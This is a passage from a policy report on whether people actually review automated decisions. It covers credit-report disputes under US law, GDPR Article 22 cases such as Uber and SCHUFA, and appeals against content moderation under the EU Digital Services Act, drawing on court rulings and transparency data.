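Furnishers can give a complete answer with very little effort, though. Congress did not define "verify", and the bureaus treat the furnisher's code as the verification. They have some grounds for this, since the furnisher holds the account records and has its own legal duty to investigate. TransUnion told a court in Oregon that creditors are better placed than bureaus to judge accuracy, but the court said TransUnion had mischaracterised its duties. A former TransUnion dispute clerk testified that when a consumer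 and a creditor disagree, "It's up to the creditor to make the decision." In practice, the duty to delete applies mainly when a furnisher doesn't respond or fills in the form badly.

Two appeals courts have required more thorough checks. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), someone had taken out credit cards in a student's name, and TransUnion's clerks had only asked the card companies whether the details matched their records. The court held that a bureau must do more than repeat what its source reports. Its duty to look further depends on whether it has reason to think the source unreliable, for example because the consumer has warned it, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm a mistake could do.

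*Johnson v. MBNA* (2004) dealt with the furnisher, a credit card lender that held Linda Johnson liable for her ex-husband's debt. She said she was only an authorised user of his card, not a joint account holder. The original application would have settled the dispute, but MBNA threw applications away after two years, and its staff checked only her name, her address and a code on their screens. MBNA argued that the law required no more than these checks. The court disagreed, holding that an "investigation" involves "some degree of careful inquiry" and that a furnisher must reasonably investigate its records to see whether it can verify the disputed information.

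Together, the two rulings would have helped Karmolinski, whose letters gave TransUnion a reason to doubt Citibank. But under a later case, *Westra v. Credit Control* (2005), a furnisher can investigate less when the bureau tells it less. TransUnion told a debt collector that a man said an account wasn't his, but didn't mention possible identity theft or pass on his documents. The collector checked his name, address and date of birth, and the judges found this reasonable "given the scant information it received". A furnisher can therefore justify a minimal check by pointing to how little the bureau sent, while the bureau relies on the furnisher's answer. The consumer can still sue the bureau for leaving things out.

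Dispute forms now carry more information than they used to. Strickland said that e-OSCAR now sends furnishers the images that consumers upload, which leaves furnishers with one less excuse for a cursory check, although they still have to open the images. E-OSCAR deletes the material after 120 days, and Strickland's team hears almost every week from a furnisher that failed to save its own copy. An auditor who arrives a year later may therefore have no documents to check a "verified" response against.

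Some judges have also narrowed the bureaus' duty by excusing them from disputes they can characterise as "legal", or from errors that are not "objective and verifiable". There is a case for this, because a bureau can look up whether a payment arrived but can't easily rule on whether a contract was valid. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (June 2026) objects that judges have applied the idea to plain identity theft. In a Florida case, the victim lost even though the thief had pleaded guilty. The Center also argues that the doctrine reverses the burden of proof, because the statute requires deletion whenever the bureau can't verify an item, whatever the reason. The statute's wording seems to support this argument.

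### The price of an investigation

Wu's court records show what the bureaus paid for this work. Before mid-2004, when Equifax still handled some disputes in-house, it spent an average of $4.67 per dispute. It then paid a contractor in Jamaica $1.08 per dispute, and a later one in the Philippines $0.57 per letter, however many accounts the letter disputed. The Philippine clerks could not phone or email anyone about a case. TransUnion paid its Indian contractor $8 an hour and set production targets. Experian kept the work in the United States, but a clerk there who handled only fraud claims had to process about 13 an hour, or one every four and a half minutes, to qualify for a bonus.

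Equifax could make money on a dispute letter. The bureaus charged furnishers at least $0.25 for each form sent through e-OSCAR, so a letter about five accounts brought in at least $1.25 and cost $0.57 to process, though the $0.57 wouldn't include every cost of running the system. The furnishers are also the bureaus' main customers, and consumers can't take their files elsewhere.

These prices are old, and software has since become the cheaper option. In *How Automated Credit Dispute Handling Can Reduce Costs by 90%*, a 2023 article for a lenders' trade association, Sridhar, Holland and Ruschell describe a prototype from their firm, FTI Consulting, that automates a furnisher's work on disputes. The prototype leaves one main step to a person, because "some manual validation is expected for a reasonable investigation". They allow one minute for this step, a tenth of the time they give for manual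 processing, and suggest that lenders spend the savings on harder disputes. The 90% figure is an estimate by a firm with a product to promote, and they give no error rates.

E-OSCAR offers software that connects its system directly to a furnisher's. E-OSCAR (2025) says that disputes load automatically, that "Your team or automation rules process the dispute", and that the answers go back automatically. A consumer could tick a box online and get a "verified" result without anyone having looked at the dispute. How often this happens isn't known. The FCRA doesn't specify who must review a dispute, and it doesn't expressly forbid this practice.

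### Credit repair firms and the bureaus' reply

The bureaus say a large share of the disputes they receive aren't genuine. Credit repair firms charge people to get negative entries removed from their files, and some firms dispute accurate entries in bulk. The bureaus' trade association estimated in 2007 that such firms were involved in 30% of disputes. A later study for the bureaus found signs of shared wording in nearly half of complaints to the CFPB, and in 2022 the association's president called such complaints "bogus".

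Furnishers have similar stories. Strickland described a car lender whose customer made 38 monthly payments and then claimed that an identity thief had taken out the loan, although the lender had video of the customer filling in the application. Some furnishers believe that as many as 75% of the blocks placed on accounts after such claims are illegitimate, though Strickland offered no data to support this.

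The bureaus also dispute how common errors are. A study they commissioned put the share of inaccurate reports below 3%, but it counted a report as inaccurate only if a lender had refused the person credit, the person had then disputed the report, and the lender had reversed its decision. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2012 that one consumer in five had a verified error and one in 20 had an error serious enough to affect the price or availability of credit, according to *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019). Even on those figures, most people's files have no verified errors, so a furnisher that answers "verified" without looking will often be right, which makes the habit hard to detect.

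Mass filings burden the bureaus, and the law lets a bureau drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous. Wu thinks frivolous disputes are fairly easy to identify, because credit repair letters tend to be generic and to attack every negative entry at once. The bureaus' methods were cruder. Experian looked at features such as ink colour and font, and TransUnion at the size and colour of envelopes, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). These screens also caught people who had copied the sample letters that the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission publish for consumers.

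The CFPB tested the screens on complaints that it forwards to the bureaus, a separate channel from ordinary disputes. In 2020 and 2021, the bureaus sent a standard reply to any complaint that looked like the work of a third party. They later relaxed this practice. Among complaints that received a real answer from staff who had worked in both periods, the bureaus reported a correction or other relief for 14% under the strict screens and more than 56% later. If the screens had mostly removed bogus complaints, the rate should have been higher under the strict screens.

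That is strong evidence against the screens, but it doesn't show that 56% of the complaints were justified. The CFPB had publicly criticised the bureaus in January 2022, and they may have started deleting entries just to close complaints. "Relief" also covered any change the bureau reported, including a wrong one. One consumer complained that their file listed addresses that weren't theirs, and said Equifax then removed the correct address and kept a wrong one.

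In July 2022, consumers sent the same complaint, with the same attachments, to all three bureaus on the same day, and the results are a better guide to the quality of the work.

| Bureau | Complaints and dispute staff, 2019 | Same, 2021 | Identical complaints, July 2022 | Answered with a change to the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 1,300 | 1,040 | 8,693 | 51% |
| Experian (dispute staff only) | 550 | 730 | 8,454 | 29% |
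| TransUnion | 255 | 171 | 8,685 | 45% |

The CFPB had to estimate Equifax's rate from the wording of its replies. Some of the gap may exist because an entry had already been removed from one bureau's file but not from another's. Even so, careful investigators would be unlikely to differ this much. In another complaint, a victim of identity theft listed seven accounts. TransUnion deleted four, updated two and verified one. Experian either deleted one or no longer had it on file, and confirmed with the furnishers that the rest were accurate.

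Experian hired more people but changed the fewest files, so staff numbers don't explain the results. Equifax attributed its staff cuts to automation. The CFPB accepted that automation can free staff for harder cases, but its findings on the screens suggest that the bureaus had also used software to decide which complaints to answer.

### Reform and the Experian lawsuit

Regulators have tried several times to fix the dispute system since Wu's first study. A 2009 rule made furnishers investigate disputes that consumers send them directly, although consumers can't sue to enforce it. The CFPB began supervising the bureaus, and in 2015 more than 30 state attorneys general reached a settlement with them that required a range of changes. Wu, Best and Mancini concluded in 2019 that the central problem remained. Some furnishers still made perfunctory checks, and the bureaus still accepted furnishers'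 answers over court judgments and police reports. The three lawyers recommended a right of appeal and a duty on bureaus to analyze disputes independently.

The National Consumer Law Center described much the same system in June 2026, including the codes, and counted 5 million complaints to the CFPB about the big three bureaus in 2025. There had been about 380,000 credit reporting complaints of all kinds between July 2011 and early 2019. The rise can't measure how much worse the bureaus have become, because credit repair firms and easier letter-writing would also raise the number. The CFPB noted in its 2023 report that ChatGPT could already write dispute letters, and that these letters may share phrases and trigger the bureaus' screens even when genuine consumers send them.

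The Center wants state attorneys general to take over because the Trump administration has sidelined the CFPB. In May 2025, the agency withdrew its 2022 circular on how to investigate disputes, among other documents, but its largest case on the subject, filed against Experian on January 7, 2025, has continued. According to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the complaint accuses Experian of routinely forwarding disputes and adopting the furnisher's answer, even when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. *Cushman* requires a bureau to look further in a similar situation. The CFPB also alleges that Experian failed to delete unverified items and let deleted ones return when a new furnisher reported them.

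Experian called the suit an "attempt to legislate through enforcement" and argued that it came too late, Law360 reported. In March 2025, the judge refused the CFPB's own request to pause the case while its new acting director reviewed it. In May she found some of the claims too old but let others proceed, including one that Experian had failed to send furnishers complete records of disputes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025). The CFPB amended its complaint twice to deal with the time limit, and in October the judge ordered Experian to answer it. In January 2026 she struck out one of Experian's defences, based on the CFPB's delay in suing, and left others in place, according to Orrick's *District court orders to strike one affirmative defense after CFPB motion* (2026).

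The CFPB lists the case as still in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. No court has yet ruled on whether Experian's investigations were reasonable. The answer may depend on what Experian's staff did when a furnisher they had reason to distrust sent back a "verified" code.

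## What has the GDPR's right to human intervention meant in practice?

Unlike the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the GDPR expressly gives people a right to human intervention, though only against solely automated decisions. This right, in Article 22, has applied since May 2018. In the best-known cases, people have mostly used the article to get an explanation from a company rather than a human review of the decision. Courts have said much more about which decisions the article covers than about what the human reviewer must do.

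### The ban and the way around it

The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention as examples of decisions that Article 22 restricts. A company that makes such a decision when no exception applies breaks the law even if nobody complains. Some lawyers had argued that the article protected only people who invoked it, but the EU Court of Justice rejected that reading in 2023.

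Article 22 guarantees human intervention only under the contract and consent exceptions. If a company relies instead on a law that authorises the decision, that law must contain its own "suitable measures", which need not include a reviewer. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the company also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Separate articles entitle people to learn that a solely automated decision exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

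A company that avoids Article 22 by putting a person into the process beforehand also has a much weaker duty to explain the logic.

Suppose a lender relying on Article 22's contract exception uses software that rejects 10,000 applications a month, and 2% of the rejected applicants ask for a person to review the decision (the figures are invented). Giving each of them a careful 20-minute review takes about 67 hours a month. If staff instead click through all 10,000 refusals before they go out, at 30 seconds each, that takes about 83 hours. Reading every file for six minutes would take 1,000 hours. Clicking through every refusal therefore takes slightly more staff time than careful review on request, and the lender's reason for choosing it would be to avoid Article 22 altogether.

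Europe's data protection authorities warned in joint guidelines in 2018 that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. These guidelines don't bind courts, however, and a group of drivers brought the first prominent court case to test the idea.

### Uber's risk team

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the drivers received a breach-of-contract notice, lost a significant part of their income, and had no personal contact with the company. They asked Uber for their data and for the logic behind the decision.

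Uber answered that there was no automated decision to explain, because software only flagged accounts and two members of a specialist risk team had to agree before Uber closed one. A court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021. On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than most reviews in this field, which require only one person to sign off.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on April 4, 2023. It found that the human review was not much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of Jacob Turner, a barrister who had assisted the drivers' lawyer. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and Uber owed the drivers an explanation. Uber could not withhold one by citing trade secrets, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Three of the four drivers won on this point, according to *Uber judgment*,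 a note on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

The judges examined what the reviewers had done, not just whether a review step existed. Edelman's theory would predict the opposite. But their finding was about these drivers and the evidence Uber produced. A company with better records of its reviewers' reasoning might have won, and a Dutch appeals court doesn't bind judges in other countries.

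The court decided two linked cases on the same day, one against Uber and one against its rival Ola. Across the three cases, it treated several kinds of decision as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for the probability of fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ola had already lost part of its case in 2021. The UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reported that the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, called that ruling the first he knew of in which a court found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. No platform could have a person approve each ride before sending it to a driver, so human review of decisions like these can only come afterwards, when a driver objects.

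According to ADCU, the drivers' union, Uber had to give the drivers who won their case the factors behind its decisions and their approximate weights, so that they could challenge the decisions. Six months later, a district court found that Uber had not complied for two of the drivers. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2023).

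### When the score is the decision

Uber made its own decisions, but in German consumer lending two companies share the work. A credit bureau calculates how likely someone is to repay, and a bank grants or refuses the loan. The largest bureau is SCHUFA.

After a lender turned down an applicant known in court papers as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed OQ's credit score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the regional data protection authority, which declined to pursue the complaint, so OQ sued the authority. An administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

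In its judgment of December 7, 2023, case C-634/21, the Court held that producing a credit score could itself count as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had stated that too low a score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have to explain it to OQ but generally wouldn't know how the score worked, while SCHUFA would know but wouldn't have to explain it.

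This is a large change for companies that sell scores and recommendations, whose standard defence is that they only supply a number and the customer decides. That defence helped CoreLogic in the American tenant-screening case, where the judges held that the landlord had caused the refusal. Under the EU's very different law, a scoring company can make a solely automated decision even if it never meets the applicant and someone else signs the refusal letter.

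| How the lender reaches a refusal | Who makes a solely automated decision? |
|---|---|
| Its own software refuses, and nobody looks | The lender |
| A loan officer reads the file and could approve the loan | Nobody |
| A loan officer clicks to confirm whatever the software recommends | The lender, if a court finds out how the officer works |
| A loan officer draws strongly on a credit bureau's score | The bureau |

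Under this test, whether SCHUFA makes a decision depends on how its customers behave, which SCHUFA may not know and can't easily control. If two banks bought the same score, and one treated it as final while the other treated it as one factor among several, Article 22 would cover SCHUFA's calculation only for the first bank. The Court didn't say how much a bank must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". After the ruling, SCHUFA said most of its customers had told it that the score was important to them but not usually decisive on its own. That may be true, but every bank has a reason to say it. Counting how often a bank lends to people whose scores fall below its threshold would test the claim.

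It is also unclear who should intervene when an applicant asks for a human. An employee at the bureau can correct an entry and recalculate the score, but the loan is granted by a loan officer, who can't see how the score was calculated. The judgment left open whether a German law on scoring authorises the practice, and the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about this. If the law does authorise it, that law's own safeguards would be the relevant ones.

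### Filters before the first human

*Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, examined the general problem two years before the SCHUFA judgment. It identified five complications for Article 22 when machines handle some stages of a decision and people handle others. In a hypothetical example that illustrates most of them, software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants for a job, and a recruiter carefully reads the other 100 applications and picks someone.

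This process has plenty of human involvement overall, but none for the 900 rejected applicants. An auditor who watched the recruiter at work would find nothing wrong. Binns and Veale call attention to this kind of selective automation, in which a company can truthfully describe a thorough human review that never reaches the people who most need it.

It is also hard to say whether the decision is the score, the rule that cuts off everyone below a certain score, or the employer's final choice. The SCHUFA judgment helps by allowing an early stage to count as the decision. The case is fairly easy for the 900, since the employer followed the software's result without looking, which goes further than drawing strongly on it.

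The third complication is how to judge whether a decision's effects are significant. The software sorted all 1,000 applicants, but only 900 were worse off for it. If Article 22 depends on the effects a system could have, it covers all 1,000. If it depends on the effects that occurred, the employer can't know whether an applicant is covered until the software has sorted them, which is late to find an exception or arrange a reviewer.

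Automation early in a process can also rule out outcomes that a later reviewer might have chosen. The recruiter has full authority over the 100 applications but cannot hire even the best candidate among the 900 already screened out. A loan officer might be free to choose only among the interest rates the software allows. A reviewer in that position could pass a test of authority and competence, because both would be real within the remaining options.

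Finally, Binns and Veale argued that attention to the final step can distract from the earlier ones, where a single profile may feed many later decisions. They doubted that courts and regulators could draw clear, fair and consistent rules from these complications. The SCHUFA judgment has settled one version of the problem, where a company sells a single score and the buyer nearly always follows it. It gives less guidance on a pipeline of six programs, each with a modest influence on the next.

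### Explanations instead of reviewers

A human reviewer can do little for someone who doesn't know why an automated decision went against them. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's finances as too weak. The agency resisted explaining the rating, even after an Austrian court had ruled that it owed more information.

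The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula wouldn't be enough, because few people could understand it. The agency might instead show how far different data would have changed the result. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law can't automatically deny an explanation because it would reveal trade secrets.

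The Court tied this right to the safeguards in Article 22(3), since people can't effectively contest a decision or give their view of it without knowing the reasons. A phone customer who knows the reasons can ask for human intervention by writing "you have me at an address I left in 2019" instead of "please look again". That gives the reviewer a specific fact to check and makes it harder to simply agree with the software.

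Regulators have begun to enforce the duty to explain. On September 30, 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a fine of €492,000 against an unnamed financial company for failing to explain properly why its software had rejected several customers' credit card applications. The customers had good credit and had asked for an explanation. The authority set a lower fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

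SCHUFA has responded with a simpler product. Its new score, introduced in 2026, runs from 100 to 999 points and is based on 12 criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their current address. Consumers can see how many points they get for each criterion and add them up themselves. The new score doesn't add a human reviewer, but for someone with a wrong address on file it could well be more useful than a loan officer who sees only the total. Someone whose data are all correct but whose circumstances don't fit the 12 criteria still needs a person with the power to make an exception.

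### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. At the same time, it separately proposed amending the EU's AI Act, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. People use "Digital Omnibus" for both proposals. Member states gave final approval to the AI Act amendment in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That amendment came into force in July and does not change Article 22.

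The Commission's text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which a company may make them. These are the three existing exceptions, and human intervention remains one of the safeguards. The important change is to the contract exception, under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", meaning by a person.

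The Commission's stated reason for the change is legal certainty. The existing exception requires automation to be necessary, and on a strict reading it almost never is, because a person with enough time could decide almost any loan application. That reading would leave the exception nearly empty, although the 2018 guidelines accept that automation can be necessary when, for example, an employer receives an exceptionally large number of applications. Business groups have welcomed the change. A wider exception might also reduce the incentive to fake human involvement, since a lender that could safely automate in the open and offer a proper reviewer to anyone who asked would have less reason to pay people to click.

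EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal turns a ban with limited exceptions into a conditional permission, loosens the necessity test, and risks making human intervention a formality. The first objection is partly about wording, because a company without one of the three grounds would break the law under either version. But judges tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, and they may not read a list of permissions as narrowly.

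The objection about necessity seems more serious. A company now has to argue that it needs to automate. Without that test, far more decisions could lawfully be made with no human involved, and the people affected would have to rely on asking for a human reviewer afterwards. None of the judgments described above sets out what that reviewer has to do.

The package would also change the right of access to personal data, and this could matter more to some people. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. It also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their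 data". Under that rule, Uber could have argued that drivers who wanted their jobs back were abusing the right.

Member states have softened the text. Their first draft, in February 2026, appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22 entirely, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. A milder version of that structure returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the April draft, describes it as keeping the prohibition with limited exemptions. But the preamble makes clear that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which preserves much of the Commission's proposed change to the ban's main exception.

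The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (May 2026), restores the words "right not to be subject to". Its preamble adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one, but it doesn't include human review among the options. The draft would also require companies to demonstrate an "abusive intention" before refusing access requests.

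Some supporters of reform think the member states have conceded too much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council for shortening the statute and lengthening the preamble, which leaves more to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The criticism is of the data rules in general, but it also applies to the April compromise on Article 22.

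Ambassadors agreed on the member states' negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament's draft report would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the Commission's changes. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, some to strengthen protections and others to weaken them. The original Article 22 remains the law until the two institutions agree on a text.

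## Who decides appeals against content moderation?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is clearer than Article 22 of the GDPR about when a person has to be involved. A platform's software can remove a post or suspend an account without anyone looking at it, but if the user complains, the platform must not leave the answer to software alone. Platforms now publish figures on how often these complaints succeed, but the figures don't show who decided the complaints.

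### From removal to outside review

A case starts when software or staff find a post that seems to break the platform's rules, or when someone reports it. Software makes most of the first decisions. Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). These figures exclude advertising and Facebook's marketplace. Matching tools delete copies of material that Meta has already banned. For anything new, an AI model may remove the post, show it to fewer people, leave it alone or pass it to a moderator. Software also ranks the posts in the moderators' queue by how serious they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule.

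Meta says that people review all reports of illegal content, though a duplicate report gets the same answer as the first. This commitment does not cover appeals.

The platform must then send the user a statement of reasons. A vague statement makes the later steps much less useful. The German civil liberties group GFF complained that Instagram users often can't tell why a post broke the rules or why they lost an account, which leaves them with little to argue.

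The next step is the internal complaint under Article 20, which is free. People can use it if the platform removed their post or rejected their report. Husovec (2024) infers in *Fair Moderation Process* that the platform has to keep disputed posts until the six-month complaint period ends, because it must be able to reverse its decision. The platform must answer with a reasoned decision. Small firms are exempt from these requirements.

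A user who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body under Article 21, or to court. The *Transparency Report* of Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body, describes a successful appeal. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, and the user went to the Centre in March 2025. TikTok sent the Centre the post in May. The reviewers found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore the post and cancel the penalty on the account. TikTok did both, although the recommendation wasn't binding.

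### How much can software decide?

Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise the answers to complaints. A platform clearly complies if a moderator reads the complaint, looks at the post and decides, but it clearly breaks the rule if a program answers every complaint and nobody checks.

Most practical arrangements fall between these two. Suppose software proposes an answer to every complaint and a moderator clicks to confirm it. A person has taken part in each decision, so the platform can say that none was solely automated, but the review may be nominal. Or suppose software answers every complaint and a team of experts checks 1% of the answers each week and corrects the system. The experts' review may be excellent, but 99% of the people who complained got an answer that no human had seen.

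Griffin and Stallman, writing in Verfassungsblog, prefer the second arrangement. If software keeps misclassifying news reports about terrorism as recruitment propaganda, a moderator working through complaints restores one report at a time. An expert who spots the pattern can correct the system and prevent thousands of wrong removals, including removals of posts by people who would never have complained. This works only if the experts can see what triggered the software and their corrections change how it behaves.

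That is a good argument for sampling but a weaker one for dropping individual review. Sampling finds common mistakes, so it is least likely to help users with unusual cases, who most need a human reviewer. Under Griffin and Stallman's proposal, those users would be guaranteed one only if their whole account was at stake.

In Husovec's reading, humans must oversee the reasoned decisions, and users can expect at least a proper response to the objections they raised. A few years ago, such a response would have been fair evidence that a person had read the complaint, but a language model can now write one in seconds.

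The law also doesn't define "appropriately qualified". Husovec suggests that future codes of conduct may specify the qualifications and working conditions of the people who handle complaints. Until then, a platform could apply the phrase to a lawyer, or to a contractor with two weeks' training who doesn't speak the language of the post.

### Contractors, quotas and minutes

Large platforms outsource most of their moderation to countries with lower wages and weaker labour protection, according to Griffin and Stallman. The moderators follow rigid workflows and must meet quotas that leave no time for nuance. Husovec describes moderation as an industry of its own with large outside suppliers, and cites a 2021 *New York Times* article that put the consulting firm Accenture's work for Facebook at $500 million a year. Neither account separates appeals from first decisions, but moderators who review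 appeals in the same kind of queue will be under the same pressures.

Compliance software can take over much of the rest. It can match a complaint to the original decision, sort it by language and policy, suggest an outcome and fill in the reply. The official paperwork suits such software because the EU's public database accepts statements of reasons only in fixed fields, and since July 2025 platforms have had to use machine-readable templates for their transparency reports. A tool can complete every field without anyone having read the complaint, and Waldman's prediction that privacy vendors build the parts of a law that are easy to code would apply here too.

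TikTok's figures allow a rough estimate of the time available for each case. It had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year but far fewer than the 6,354 it had in October 2024 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). In the second half of 2025, TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints. If its moderators each worked 140 hours a month and did nothing but answer complaints, they could have spent about 12 minutes on each one. If complaints took up a tenth of their time, they would have had about 72 seconds, barely enough to watch some of the videos.

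The one-tenth figure is a guess, since a headcount doesn't show how TikTok divides its moderators' time. Many complaints are also easy, and good software could answer a lot of these correctly. But unless TikTok gives complaints a large share of its moderators' hours, or has many more people working on them elsewhere, it can't be giving most complaints a careful human review.

### Conflicting records of automation

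According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, very large platforms must publish reports every six months on their moderation teams' qualifications and languages and their software's error rates. They must also file each statement of reasons, including whether automation played a part, in a public database, so in principle anyone can compare the reports with the database.

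Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025 against the platforms' own reports. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't mark a single statement as fully automated. Pinterest claimed very high levels of full automation in its report but recorded a partly automated decision in nearly all of its statements. X marked practically all of its statements as involving no automation while claiming to have handled the posts on the day they appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. X also reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

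Some of the conflict probably comes from confusion rather than concealment. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X produce the two sets of records, and "automated" can mean that software found the post, judged it or both. These records describe first decisions, which should be easier to document than appeals. If a platform's own documents contradict each other about whether a person removed a post, the platform should have to offer more than a box in a form as evidence that a person reviewed the complaint.

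### Fifty million reversals

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. These almost 50 million reversals helped users recover posts and accounts, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents them as a success for users' rights.

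Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the very large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints (39.1%). Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Reversal rates varied widely. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, Google Shopping 90.3% and Amazon 67.1%, while TikTok reversed 46.2%, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%.

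SHEIN's high reversal rate may mean that its reviewers are unusually honest or that its first decisions are unusually bad. Perhaps it takes down listings over a missing document and restores them when the seller uploads it, in which case the appeal is part of the paperwork. YouTube's low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. The platform may rarely make mistakes, its reviewers may approve whatever the software did, or it may receive many appeals with little chance of success.

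A high reversal rate also doesn't mean that most of a platform's decisions are wrong, because most people never complain. TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the same half-year were correct, as Social Media Today reported. This could be true even though TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions people complained about. Those reversals numbered about 7.1 million, just under 3% of the 259 million removals and other measures TikTok reported taking on its own initiative. The comparison is loose, since some complaints came from people whose reports TikTok had rejected.

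None of these rates shows who made the decision. Two platforms could each receive 1,000 complaints and reverse 400. On the first, moderators read all 1,000 and find 400 mistakes. On the second, a newer model rescores the posts and restores the 400 that now fall below the threshold, and a supervisor approves the whole batch. Both platforms would report the same result. The second may have restored the right posts, but its users didn't get a human review. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, makes no exception for decisions in the user's favour, although users who get their accounts back are unlikely to ask whether a person was involved.

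The success rate also depends on what a platform counts as a complaint. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 appeals from people who had reported posts on Tumblr, the blogging site it owns. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classed the other 144 as invalid because they didn't contest an earlier decision. The success rate is one in 153 if the invalid appeals count and one in nine if they don't. The law allows suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, and YouTube imposed 1.5 million of them in six months, over 90% of the total by Maynard's count. Some users do flood complaint systems with junk, but when US credit bureaus screened for it, they also caught genuine complaints.

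### When the outside reviewer has nothing to review

Outside bodies are a useful check on these figures because someone other than the platform looks at the post, but very few disputes reach them. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Of those that ended in a decision, 85.5% went against the platform, which seems to reflect very badly on internal review.

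Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed post, and if nothing arrives within 30 days, it may decide for the user by default, without having seen the post. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were defaults. Platforms lost 1,714 of the other 2,907, or 59%. Including the defaults raises their loss rate to 88%.

| Type of dispute | Decided by default | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned after review |
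|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended accounts | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed posts | about 1,200 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Posts left up despite a report | about 1,100 | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

(The default figures for the three types are approximate, and the one for suspended accounts is what remains after subtracting the other two.)

The 72% figure may understate how often platforms failed to supply the content. If a post is still online, the Centre can follow the user's link and review it without the platform's help, so the platform may have sent nothing in some of the 2,907 reviewed cases.

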